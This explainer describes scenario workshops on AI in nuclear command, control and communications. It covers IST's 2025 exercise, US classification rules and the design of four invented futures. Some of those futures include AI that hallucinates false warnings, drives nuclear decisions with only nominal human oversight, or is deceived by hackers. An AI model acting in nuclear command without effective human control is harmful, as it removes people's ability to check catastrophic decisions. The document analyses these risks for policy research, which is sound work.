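# Scenario workshops on AI and nuclear risk without classified information

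## What is a scenario workshop, and why use one for AI and nuclear weapons?

A scenario workshop is a facilitated meeting in which participants analyse one or more invented situations or futures instead of debating the present directly. Companies, armed forces and research institutes have held such meetings for decades. More recently, some organisers have brought together officials, nuclear specialists and AI developers to discuss how artificial intelligence could change the risk of nuclear war. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, did so in Washington on 10 April 2025.

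Scenario workshops use invented material because there is so little real evidence. Nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other. The only two atomic bombs ever used in war were those the United States dropped in August 1945 on Japan, which had none. Since then there have been tests, crises and false alarms, nearly all of them before modern AI existed. Machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, came late to nuclear command, and governments keep most of their use of it secret. Researchers therefore can't compare outcomes before and after AI was introduced, as road-safety researchers can compare accidents before and after the introduction of a new kind of brake.

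Informed people can therefore disagree without either side being able to refute the other. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) sets out the cases for and against the view that AI will undermine strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. Horowitz finds logical arguments on both sides and concludes that it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about the matter.

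### What AI could do inside nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, support decisions and carry nuclear orders. In the United States, it ranges from satellites that detect the heat of a rising missile to crews who check launch orders in their bunkers. Its designers must ensure that the weapons are always available when the president orders their use and never go off otherwise. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, lists the five functions that the US government assigned to NC3 in 2022: detecting and characterising an attack, adaptive planning, holding conferences for the president's decision, receiving and executing orders, and managing the forces. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, counts more than 100 separate NC3 systems in the US Air Force alone.

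Much of the argument about AI concerns three tasks. One is strategic warning, which IST used in its exercise to mean the detection and assessment of nuclear threats from satellite, radar and other intelligence. AI could help analysts tell a missile from space debris or a reflection of the sun, and recognizing a launch sooner would give a leader more minutes to think. But there is no large set of data on real nuclear attacks, so, as Horowitz points out, developers would have to train the software on simulated ones, and it might fail on something the simulation left out. Operators who had come to trust the software might then pass the error on, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. In 1983, when the Soviet satellite warning system reported incoming American missiles, the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it had malfunctioned. An officer with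 a better system might be less inclined to doubt it.

Because attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, and that a detector catches 99.9 per cent of attacks but also raises a false alarm on one in a thousand days without an attack. Over a million days, it would give about a thousand false alarms and one true one, so a single alarm would have roughly a one in a thousand chance of being real. This is why American practice requires corroboration from independent sensors.

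Decision support means tools that analyse information or compare options but leave the decisions to people. Hays imagines something like a wargame running in near real time, with software that models how a crisis could escalate, simulates an adversary's reactions and suggests options that the staff had missed. Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, worries about false confidence. An office with no formal link to nuclear command might use a language model to summarise intelligence reports. That summary could shape an assessment and then a briefing, and the president might read a confident sentence without knowing that a language model had contributed to it.

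Adaptive targeting means updating nuclear target lists or plans as new intelligence arrives. AI could combine data from drones, satellites and intercepted signals fast enough to track mobile missile launchers, which move around to escape attack. It could fail by giving planners an outdated position. Horowitz stresses that knowing where a launcher is at one moment is not enough to destroy it, because it can move before the weapon arrives. Partly for this reason, Horowitz doubts that a disarming strike would tempt a sensible attacker. But the tool could do damage even when it works, because a government that believes its rival can find all its launchers has a reason to use them early, whether or not the belief is true.

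### What the public knows in late 2026

Specialists disagree about how much AI is already inside NC3, partly because they count different things as AI. Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer for participants in IST's workshop, that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear operations for decades. Their examples include rule-based missile-warning software and Pathfinder, which NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, uses to combine data from more than 300 sensors. Shanahan, writing in the same month, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, though he thought AI would almost certainly enter neighbouring systems.

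Definitions explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, told the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also spoke of working towards adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture. That sounds like an intention, which makes Shanahan's statement seem too strong.

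Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged in June that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some nuclear projects continued, such as work on NC3 cybersecurity. The public knows less about China. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that both China and the United States showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems.

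Governments have promised human control more readily than they have described their systems, and the promises differ in scope. In November 2024 China and the United States affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which leaves open what machines may do before that decision. American, British and French policy also covers all actions critical to "informing and executing" that decision. The broadest wording is in the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands human control and oversight of NC3 systems as a whole. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-weapon state voted in favour (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*). The United States and Russia had both voted no in committee the month before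 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

Governments have made several statements in the past two months but given little detail. In October 2026, India told a UN committee that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to the US Treasury secretary in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. His quoted words do not mention nuclear weapons. The same day, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace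 declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states had boycotted the conference, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

Nobody has settled what human control means in practice. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has urged China and the United States to agree on a definition, because otherwise both could use the same words to justify quite different degrees of automation. For example, a president who has six minutes to decide, one screen and a recommendation is in the loop only in a limited sense.

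### Five ways to ask the same question

No record exists to show whether AI-assisted warning would make a leader launch nuclear weapons sooner, so researchers have to get answers from people. There are at least five established formats for doing this. Organisers use the names loosely, and many events mix two or three formats.

| Format | What participants do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Give their own judgement of the real world | Opinions, sometimes an agreed statement |
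| Scenario workshop | Accept a hypothetical world and analyse it | Risks, conditions, disagreements, often recommendations |
| Tabletop exercise | Say, usually in assigned roles, how they would respond to an unfolding invented crisis | Intended responses and gaps in procedure |
| Wargame | Make decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences | A record of decisions, which researchers can count across repeated games |
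| Forecasting tournament | Put probabilities on questions that events will settle by a set date | Probabilities, and later a score for each forecaster |

An expert panel can discuss, without preparation, whether AI increases nuclear risk. One member might say yes because people trust machines too much, while another says no because early detection gives people more time to respond. Such a discussion is sometimes enough, but the two experts may have different systems in mind, such as a program that sorts radar returns and a language model that briefs the president.

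A scenario workshop removes that ambiguity by fixing the premise. The organisers might describe a hypothetical world in 2031 in which the United States and China both use machines to classify missile launches within seconds, and each knows that the other does. Participants leave aside whether this will happen and work out what would follow. If the machine saves four minutes, does the president get more time to decide, or do the advisers convene earlier and expect an answer sooner? Would Chinese commanders disperse their missiles at the first sign of a crisis because they fear the American system's mistakes? The workshop will probably produce a set of conditions under which a leader would launch sooner or would wait, and some indication of where participants disagreed, but no probabilities unless someone asks for them.

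In a tabletop exercise, participants act as decision-makers rather than analysts. One plays the president and another the head of Strategic Command. A facilitator tells them that the system reports three missiles with 94 per cent confidence but radar has detected nothing yet, and each says what he or she would do. The group may discover that nobody at the table knows who has the authority to overrule the machine's classification, a useful finding that they could easily miss in a general discussion.

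A wargame adds an opponent and consequences. If the players launch, the other side responds, and the game continues from there. Researchers who can recruit enough players can also turn the game into an experiment by randomly giving half the teams an AI-assisted display and the other half a conventional one, then comparing how many teams in each group launch and how quickly. Of the five formats, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of AI on behaviour. However, the players know that no real city will be destroyed, so they may not act as they would in a real crisis.

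The forecasting tournament cannot use the question as it stands, because outsiders must be able to check whether the forecast event happened. Its organisers might instead ask for a conditional forecast, which is the probability of an outcome if a stated situation occurs. For example, they might ask how likely a nuclear-armed state is to disclose a serious false alarm by 2035 if it confirms by 2030 that it uses machine learning in missile warning. Many tournaments score the answers with the Brier rule, which squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 20 per cent would score 0.04 if there were no disclosure and 0.64 if there were one. If no state confirms such use by 2030, the question lapses and no forecasts are scored. Even a forecast that scored well would concern disclosures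 of false alarms, which is a different question from what a frightened leader would do.

Shanahan argues that exercises, wargames and tabletop simulations are crucial but insufficient, because no current model can capture the whole of NC3 in a real crisis. Participants in a scenario workshop have the more modest task of reasoning carefully about a situation described to them, without trying to reproduce the whole system. The idea that this might be worth doing for nuclear war is about seventy years old.

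### From RAND to Shell

The scenario method took shape at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that advised the US Air Force. Herman Kahn, a physicist there in the 1950s, wanted planners to think through how a nuclear war might begin, proceed and end, when many of them preferred not to think past the first explosion. *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) discusses the two real world wars and a series of invented ones, each fought with the technology of its supposed date. In *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962), Kahn argued that invented cases can serve to some extent as artificial case histories because real ones are scarce. *The Year 2000* (1967), which he wrote with Anthony Wiener, describes a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events, used mainly to draw attention to causes and to the points at which somebody could have decided differently, rather than to predict the future.

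Kahn's scenarios were texts, written largely by an analyst at a desk, while some of his RAND colleagues put people into invented situations. Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier described the results in "Some Observations on Political Gaming" (*World Politics*, 1959). In the mid-1950s they had specialists play the governments of different countries. Referees ruled on whether moves were plausible, and a player called "Nature" introduced events outside any government's control, such as the death of a leader. Goldhamer and Speier originally hoped to try out political strategies, but ended up impressed by how much the players learned about the pressures and uncertainties under which governments decide. They made no strong claim to have forecast anything. Today's tabletop exercises and political wargames descend from these crisis games, and scenario workshops borrow their practice of gathering people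 with different expertise around one invented situation.

The oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought scenarios into business in the early 1970s, with a different aim. Pierre Wack, who led the work, described it in "Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead", published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985. Shell's planners had relied on forecasts, which worked well enough while the oil market grew steadily. Wack thought little of the team's first scenarios, because they only listed uncertainties that managers already knew about and didn't help them make decisions. Later versions separated what was bound to happen from what was still uncertain, and showed managers why the oil-exporting countries might soon prefer to hold back production. The price shock came in October 1973. Wack cared more about whether the scenarios had changed how managers understood the oil market than about whether they were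 accurate, and he considered any set that didn't change this understanding a failure. People nonetheless often retell the episode as a successful prediction.

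## What does secrecy keep out of the discussion, and how does an invented world help?

Shell's planners and the managers they advised worked for the same company, so they could discuss its figures openly. Nobody can speak that openly at a workshop on AI and nuclear command. The sixty people who met at the invitation of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) in April 2025 included the director for NC3 in the Pentagon's acquisition office and the head of the US Air Force's NC3 division, as well as staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir. The officials presumably knew a good deal that they could not lawfully share with most of the others. According to IST's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025), the team wrote its scenarios as alternative futures partly to avoid the constraints of classification.

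### What is secret and what is public

The outline of American nuclear command is public. The Pentagon publishes a handbook that covers it, and senior officers testify about it to Congress. The secrets are mostly details, but those details would settle many arguments about AI.

| Subject | What outsiders can find out | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The purpose and main functions of NC3, and the names of many of its parts | How the parts connect in detail, and which backup takes over when one fails |
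| Vulnerabilities | Weaknesses that such systems tend to have, and some past false alarms | Which weaknesses today's systems have |
| War plans | That planners prepare options for the president in advance | The targets and timings in each option |
| Intelligence on rivals | Published doctrine, speeches and research papers | What spies and sensors have found, and how they found it |

Workshop participants may ask whether a language model's summary of an intelligence report could reach the president's briefing, but the answer depends on the system's architecture. Whether an attacker could slip false data into missile warning depends on the system's vulnerabilities, and whether adaptive targeting would change much depends on how quickly planners can already swap one target for another. If someone argues that the United States must keep up with Chinese automation, the useful evidence is what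 American intelligence agencies know about it, which they won't share with the workshop.

Even the public information about the size of the NC3 network is imprecise. Shanahan's count of more than 100 NC3 systems covered only the Air Force. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) gives more than 200 programmes for the whole network in one place and more than 250 in another.

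Waiting for the archives to open doesn't help much either. American agencies must in principle release historically valuable records after 25 years, so the newest records due for release at the end of 2026 date from 2001. Agency heads may also hold back war plans still in effect, parts of older plans that survive in current ones, and anything that would reveal a current vulnerability. Historians can therefore learn a good deal about Cold War false alarms but almost nothing about machine learning in today's warning systems.

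### How the public record varies by country

In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, written for IST, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) examined what outsiders could establish about AI in the nuclear command of China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom. They call the American system the best understood because so much information about it is public. They had much less information about the other four, and the gaps were not where one might expect.

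The team found little information on whether France, an American ally, used AI in its nuclear weapons system or planned to. French law allows the government to keep documents on nuclear weapons classified indefinitely, so outside researchers cannot check how the system works. This lack of information shows even in the team's footnotes, where the source for RAMSES, the French nuclear communications network, is a conference paper about an experimental airborne radar with the same name.

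The team could report who decides whether Britain launches nuclear weapons. The prime minister alone can authorise a launch, may name deputies, and leaves a letter aboard each missile submarine with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. But the technical details of the link between London and the submarines are highly classified, so the team could only suggest where AI might fit.

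Wehsener and colleagues wrote more about Russia and China, though much of it was inference. They judged that Perimetr, the Soviet-built system for ordering retaliation after an attack, probably relies on AI-driven software, but in the same passage they described it as secretive and only "allegedly" still active. For China they drew on doctrine, academic research on satellite data, and commercial satellites that process images on board. These sources are evidence of what Chinese engineers can build, but they don't establish what the Chinese rocket force has installed.

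Because the best open information is about the United States, analysts tend to picture other countries' systems as versions of the American one, a habit the team warns against. Scenario writers can easily fall into the same habit and invent an "unnamed nuclear power" that behaves like the United States.

### The American rules on what people may say

A cleared participant is authorised to see some classified information and legally bound not to reveal it. In the United States, the rules that bind them at a workshop come mainly from a presidential order and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

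The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which federal regulations still cited in July 2026, lets officials classify information only under four conditions. The official must have the authority to classify. The information must belong to the US government, be under its control, or have been produced by or for it. It must also fall into a listed category, such as military plans, intelligence sources or the vulnerabilities of security systems. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do. How serious that damage is expected to be determines whether the label is Confidential, Secret or Top Secret.

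The condition about ownership matters most to a think tank. A scenario that private authors write from public sources would not normally meet it. Longview Philanthropy, a private funder, supported IST's 2025 workshop. The State Department had sponsored IST's 2023 study, with help from Sandia, one of the government's nuclear weapons laboratories. Work done for the government can meet the ownership condition, although the other three conditions must also hold.

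The Atomic Energy Act goes further by creating a category called Restricted Data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines this as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the nuclear material for them, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data that officials have released or moved to another category. New information that fits the definition is secret until the Department of Energy decides otherwise, which is why critics call it "born secret". It is not automatically declassified after 25 years. The Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can even classify information that private people produced without a government contract, though only in writing and with a public notice.

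Regulators have published lists of what they presume secret and what they presume open. The effects of nuclear weapons in general are open, so a workshop can discuss what a warhead would do to a city. The weapons' vulnerability to sabotage or unauthorised use is presumed secret, as are details such as where particular weapons are deployed. In May 2026 the Department of Energy moved to make these regulations lapse after five years unless the Secretary extended them (*Zero Based Regulating*, 2026). The change was due to take effect that July. The Act itself has no expiry date.

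Facts that are harmless separately can become secret when someone puts them together. The presidential order allows officials to classify a compilation if it reveals a connection that the separate items do not, and if that connection would itself qualify as secret. Suppose a budget document gives the location of a relay station, a contractor's brochure names the equipment inside, and a local newspaper reports that a storm cut its power for nine hours. A reader with all three may have found a weak point in the communications network. The nuclear regulations distinguish "association", in which two or more particular facts combine into a secret statement, from "compilation", in which many often similar items become sensitive because of how somebody selected or arranged them, or because the set is so complete. An organiser who collects everything public about a real system to make a scenario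 realistic may create such a compilation, and the rule could apply to a cleared participant who helps, even if they contribute no secrets.

A leak does not end the secrecy either. The Department of Energy's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014) bars employees and contractors with access to classified information from commenting on such information when it appears in public. A comment is any act that would help an unauthorised person find the information or learn that it is classified or technically accurate. Penalties range from administrative to criminal. Federal regulations impose a similar duty on anyone with access to Restricted Data, whichever agency they work for. So a professor without access may discuss a newspaper story about a flaw in a warhead at a workshop, but a colonel with access may not confirm or deny it.

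The policy lets employees read and collect such articles and, in official talks, discuss whatever they know to be unclassified. But the Department of Energy's training slides on the bulletin (2014) show how small a slip can be. An employee may send a colleague a link with the note "FYI", but may not add "Check out paragraph 3" if that paragraph contains the secret. Refusing to answer can also be a slip. In the slides' example, an employee answers "no" when asked whether there are nuclear weapons in country x, "no" for country y, and "no comment" for country z. The department advises giving the same general answer to every such question.

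### What changes when the premise is invented

In a discussion without a scenario, an AI developer might ask a cleared officer how often the American missile warning system mistakes something else for a missile. The officer can't give the figure or say whether an estimate in the press is too high. If she has been answering questions freely all morning, the developer could learn something from a sudden refusal. The officer will probably say that the system is very reliable, and the conversation will move on.

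Now suppose that the organisers have written a page about the year 2032, in which a nuclear-armed country uses an AI system that identifies a launch within 30 seconds and raises about one false alarm a year. The organisers made up both numbers, ideally without help from anyone who knows the real ones, and they tell the participants this. The officer no longer has to supply figures or vouch for them, because they are already on the page and nobody claims they are true. The developer can now ask her what would follow from them. She might reply that after two false alarms the crews would start waiting for radar before they woke the president, so the system's speed would gain them nothing.

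Her reply is a conditional statement about the invented system, so whether it is right doesn't depend on how often the real American system fails. The developer has learned how an experienced officer expects crews to behave under repeated false alarms, which is what he needed, without learning the real false-alarm rate.

A remark is evidence about a secret only if the speaker would be more likely to make it in one case than in another. Under Bayes' rule, a listener's new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the remark's probability in the first case to its probability in the second. If the officer would have said the same thing about waiting for radar whether the real system raised no false alarms or ten a year, that ratio is 1 and the listener's odds don't change. A well-made premise is meant to keep the ratio close to 1 for as many remarks as possible.

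An invented setting doesn't exempt a scenario from secrecy law, however. Under the nuclear regulations, classified matter is anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information, so a real weapon design remains classified even if a novelist gives it to a fictional country. The Chatham House Rule, which IST applied to its 2023 project, is a separate measure. It lets participants use what they heard but not reveal who said it. This protects speakers from embarrassment but doesn't make it lawful to disclose classified information.

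The Institute for Security and Technology reports that its invented futures allowed robust discussion. This is plausible, but it is the organisers' own judgement, and they report no comparison with a session where similar people discussed the real system. The case that the method offers protection therefore rests mainly on the reasoning above.

### Where the protection runs out

Problems arise when someone who knows the real system criticises the invented one. Experts want to correct mistakes, and organisers invite them partly to do so, but "that would never work" is a statement about the real world. The Department of Energy trains its staff to treat a remark that something will or will not work as a comment on technical accuracy, and gives the example of a person who calls a published bomb design a joke.

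An example with invented numbers shows how much a correction could reveal. Suppose a listener thinks the 30-second figure is equally likely to be close to the truth or far off. An engineer who knows the real system would object 60 per cent of the time if the figure were far off, and 10 per cent of the time if it were close. If the engineer objects, the chance that the figure is close drops from 50 per cent to about 14 per cent. If the engineer says nothing, it rises to about 69 per cent. Silence reveals less than an objection, but it still reveals something, for the same reason that the "no comment" about country z did.

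Advance checking has the same weakness. If a cleared reviewer asks the organisers to change one sentence out of forty in a draft, they learn which sentence may be close to something classified. A scenario can also come too close to the truth by accident, because its writers don't know what they need to avoid. If the finished report might contain Restricted Data, the regulations require its author to have the government review it before publication.

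Cautious people respond by holding back more than the law requires. The department itself advises its employees, "When in doubt, don't discuss it." This is sensible for a person with a career and a pension at stake, but it distorts the discussion. Anyone can safely object that people trust machines too much, but the far more useful objection that a certain kind of sensor fails in a certain kind of weather is the one most likely to go unspoken. The most informative objections may therefore be missing from the record, and nobody can count them, because a participant who explained what he had left out would be disclosing it. How much these gaps damage a workshop's conclusions depends on what the workshop concludes.

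Organisers can reduce the problem but not remove it. They can announce at the start that nobody will discuss whether the premise resembles a real system, which fits the department's advice to set ground rules before the questions begin. They can also ask about several values in turn. If the group considers systems that take 30 seconds, three minutes and ten minutes, the engineer can explain what matters in each case without indicating which is nearest to the truth. This takes more time, and it works only if the engineer shows no more interest in one value than in the others.

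### Why a secret meeting would not solve the problem

The discussion could instead be held in a secure room with only cleared people. This is necessary for some purposes, such as testing a real warning system for faults, which can't be done by discussing an imaginary one. But a clearance doesn't entitle its holder to every secret at that level. An authorised person also needs a reason to know the particular information, so two officers with the same clearance may be unable to discuss their work with each other.

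*Pathologies of Obfuscation* (Atlantic Council, February 2021), by Nina Kollars and Benjamin Schechter, who taught at the US Naval War College, describes how secrecy affects games about cyber conflict. Private security firms collect very detailed data on attacks from the clients they protect. They share some of what they know about threats, but they also have a commercial reason to keep it secret, because knowledge of a software weakness is worth money. The Pentagon keeps its data in separate special-access programmes, which are secret compartments open only to named people. Designers of conventional wargames have agreed figures for what missiles do, but Kollars and Schechter found none for cyber weapons. Even when the players are experts with clearances, each knows a different fragment, and the umpires may have to invent an effect on the spot.

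They base their argument on their experience running games and on conversations with military colleges, firms and other wargamers, and they wrote about cyber operations rather than nuclear command. They contrast cyber weapons with nuclear ones, for which authoritative data are less scattered. AI in NC3 probably falls in between. The government knows its own warheads and launch procedures well, but private firms develop much of the software and keep changing it. The Atlantic Council paper describes a game about critical infrastructure that the Naval War College repeated in 2019, two years after the first. The financial sector had adopted cloud computing between the two games, so the designers' picture of it was out of date.

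AI companies also have secrets. A developer may know how often a model failed in internal tests, what its training data contained and what the next version will be able to do. Contracts and trade-secret law protect this information, so a Top Secret clearance gives no right to see it. Staff from different firms also have to be careful in front of each other, since several of the companies at IST's workshop compete. A company can keep its test results secret indefinitely, much as the government can keep Restricted Data, whereas information classified under the presidential order has at least a nominal release date. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop expected developers to divide the data behind national-security models into more closed compartments.

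An invented premise helps here as it helps the officer. If the scenario sets the model's error rate, no company has to reveal its own, and the group can discuss what a commander would do with a tool that is wrong one time in 200. The same limits also apply. An engineer who remarks that no current model comes close to that figure has told competitors at the table something about at least one of those models.

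### Working without secrets and without a scenario

On 27 February 2025, six weeks before IST's workshop, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) held an all-day unclassified meeting on the same subject in Washington. FAS, a think tank founded by Manhattan Project scientists in 1945, organised the day with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Thirty people attended from government, Congress, universities, think tanks and philanthropy. The organisers circulated background papers beforehand and divided the day into panels on definitions, areas of unknown or high risk, how humans respond to machines, and China. They did not use a scenario or ask anyone to imagine a future world.

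The group avoided secrets by keeping its discussion general. Participants sorted the functions of NC3 by risk. They considered AI fairly safe in maintenance and force management, and more dangerous in planning, targeting and decision support. They favoured AI where the stakes were low, real data existed and a human could check the result. They also said that leaders could gain time to decide in other ways, such as changes in doctrine, and that researchers could compare these options without classified information. How the options compare is a substantial question that researchers can also answer without an invented country.

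In panels of this kind, cleared participants are still talking about the real system, so they have to be careful with every detail and tend to discuss only broad categories. They can easily agree that decision support is riskier than maintenance, but it is harder to work out what happens when two countries rely on decision support and one suspects that its data are corrupt, unless someone first specifies what each side has. IST did this by inventing states for its 2023 tabletop exercise and whole futures in 2025.

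The FAS report also shows why conclusions from an unclassified meeting need careful wording. Its opening pages state that no government guidance exists to manage the future use of AI in NC3. The detailed findings are more careful, stating that the participants did not know of such guidance or procedures. The meeting supports only this narrower claim, since a classified directive could have existed without most participants having heard of it. The background paper also quotes a policy that Congress wrote into the defence act for 2025, under which AI must not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. The policy doesn't provide a procedure for judging proposals, but it was a public form of guidance.

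## How is such a workshop designed?

The designers of a scenario workshop decide what its invented world contains, and those decisions limit what the group can find out. The decisions for the April 2025 workshop are public. *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*, a four-page handout from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), contains the scenarios, instructions and questions. Sylvia Mishra, Philip Reiner, Christian Steins and Doug Randall designed the exercise. Mishra and Reiner also wrote the primer for participants, and IST lists Randall as an adjunct adviser.

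### The question and the date

Scenario planners usually begin with a focal question that every scenario should help to answer. IST's question was how integrating novel AI into the world's NC3 systems over the next five years would transform strategic stability and deterrence. "Novel" excludes the rule-based warning software that armed forces have used for decades. The question covers all nine nuclear-armed states, although the officials IST named as participants were American. The five-year period ends in 2030, which is soon enough to matter to budget planners.

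The wording implies that integration will happen and will change something. Someone has to dispute the question before answering it if they expect AI to make little difference, perhaps because each side will still have submarines that nobody can find. The web page that introduces *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) opens with a softer version of the question, about how AI "might" transform stability. It also says that the scenarios follow current conditions and trends but "should not be viewed as fact".

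### Two uncertainties and four worlds

The next step is to choose the critical uncertainties, the important and unsettled questions on which the worlds will differ. IST's two were how far states will integrate AI into NC3 and what norms and agreements will govern AI, particularly in nuclear operations.

IST left out other questions that would have qualified, the most important of which is probably how reliable AI will become. In all four worlds AI makes dangerous mistakes or has made them recently, so no group had to consider AI that rarely makes mistakes and a government that has good reason to trust it.

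In the first world, the AI Stability Zone, AI is deeply integrated into NC3 under strict rules. AI hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs, have led to nuclear near misses in Ukraine and Taiwan and frightened governments into cooperating. Every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea has signed a declaration initiated by China and the United States, and North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, has given similar assurances in a speech. Humans stay in the loop at every stage. Compliance relies partly on zero-knowledge proofs, which prove cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Some strategists in this world doubt that the commitments would survive a crisis with only minutes to decide.

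In the AI Arms Race scenario, states have put AI into nuclear command without even discussing controls on it. Software reads battlefield intelligence and updates target lists in real time. Humans are nominally in charge but struggle to keep up with the machines. Rivals launch cyberattacks on each other's systems, and governments deliberately keep their doctrine vague.

In the Human-Controlled Stability scenario, AI errors in military exercises nearly led to real fighting, so nuclear forces still run on old hardware and use AI only for support work such as logistics, maintenance and route planning. But countries disagree about what counts as a critical function, some quietly continue their research as a hedge, and AI may already have crept into intelligence filtering or cyber defence.

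In the fourth world, Asymmetric Instability, the United States and China are cautious about AI while Russia, Pakistan and North Korea rush to adopt it, often with little human oversight. Hackers can easily break into or deceive these three states' systems, which have already raised false alarms that nearly led to escalation. The United States and China have to choose between staying exposed and joining the race.

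IST did not draw a diagram. The grid below is an inference from the two uncertainties and the four descriptions.

| | Strong norms and agreements | Weak norms and agreements |
|---|---|---|
| **High integration of AI** | AI Stability Zone | AI Arms Race |
| **Low integration of AI** | Human-Controlled Stability | Asymmetric Instability (a poor fit) |

### The cell that does not fit

In a true world of low integration and weak norms, no nuclear-armed state would rely much on AI, even though no agreement prevented it. Generals might distrust the software, or testing it might take too long. In Asymmetric Instability, three of the nine states rely on AI heavily, so integration is uneven rather than low.

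When IST departed from the grid, it introduced a problem that the grid can't represent. The extent of AI integration in "global" NC3 is a single value for nine countries. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average is 4 if all nine countries score 4, and also if three score 10 and six score 1. But only in the second case does a cautious government have to ask whether it should hold back while a rival doesn't. American officials probably find that question more pressing than any about a world where every country has integrated AI to the same extent.

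IST's workshop had no baseline scenario, so no group had to work out what would happen if the next five years resembled the last five, even though that is a serious possibility. A baseline would have combined modest use of AI with weak norms, which was roughly the situation when the workshop met and, as far as outsiders can tell, still is. No binding agreement covers AI in nuclear command.

The substitution also means that participants can isolate the effect of norms only when AI is widespread, by comparing the AI Stability Zone with the AI Arms Race. They can't do this for a world with little AI, because Human-Controlled Stability and Asymmetric Instability differ in their norms, in how much AI there is and in how evenly states have adopted it. A group that finds Asymmetric Instability more dangerous can't tell which of those differences is responsible.

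I would worry more about the names. Both worlds with strong norms have "stability" in their titles, and IST states in its descriptions whether stability holds, even though the focal question is about the effect on stability. No world combines strong agreements with a breakdown, or weak agreements with calm. Participants could still argue that an agreement would make governments complacent, and IST encouraged this by writing doubts into both stable worlds. But nothing said at the workshop can count as evidence that norms produce stability, because IST made that part of the premise.

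### Eighteen questions in three exercises

The handout has the same 18 questions for all four worlds, nine of them in the first exercise. Participants first describe the scenario in a sentence, which soon shows whether they all understand it the same way. They then name the 8 to 10 decisions or events that would have to happen by 2030 for this world to emerge. Third, they discuss what AI does in this world and what the description lacks, which gives experts a legitimate way to fill the gaps. The remaining questions cover risks and opportunities, guardrails, ways to gain military advantage while reducing risk, unintended consequences, feedback loops and non-state actors. IST put asterisks on the last two, probably because they were optional.

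The second exercise has eight questions, two each on decision support, adaptive targeting, strategic warning and "net assessment", a military term for an overall judgement. The net assessment questions are about what concerns participants most and what excites them most. The third exercise is a single question: after all four worlds, what are the biggest questions that still need answers? The day therefore ends with a research agenda, and participants never have to give a probability.

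Using the same list of questions for every world makes the answers easier to compare, but some questions don't fit some worlds. Human-Controlled Stability officially has no AI-driven targeting, so a group can't discuss how it influences deterrence. In the AI Arms Race, there are few if any safeguards to list when a group is asked which are in place. The descriptions of the worlds also vary in how much detail they give on each function.

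| World | Strategic warning | Decision support | Adaptive targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stability Zone | AI combines satellite, radar and cyber intelligence in real time | AI helps commanders refine options; only humans can order a launch | AI may not change or recommend target lists on its own |
| AI Arms Race | AI speeds up detection and may classify threats too early | AI drives decisions, with nominal human oversight | AI updates target lists in real time |
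| Human-Controlled Stability | Humans control high-level intelligence, though AI may have crept into filtering | Humans keep control of decisions | Humans keep full control |
| Asymmetric Instability | Russia, Pakistan and North Korea use AI for early warning | Not described | The same three states use AI even to select targets |

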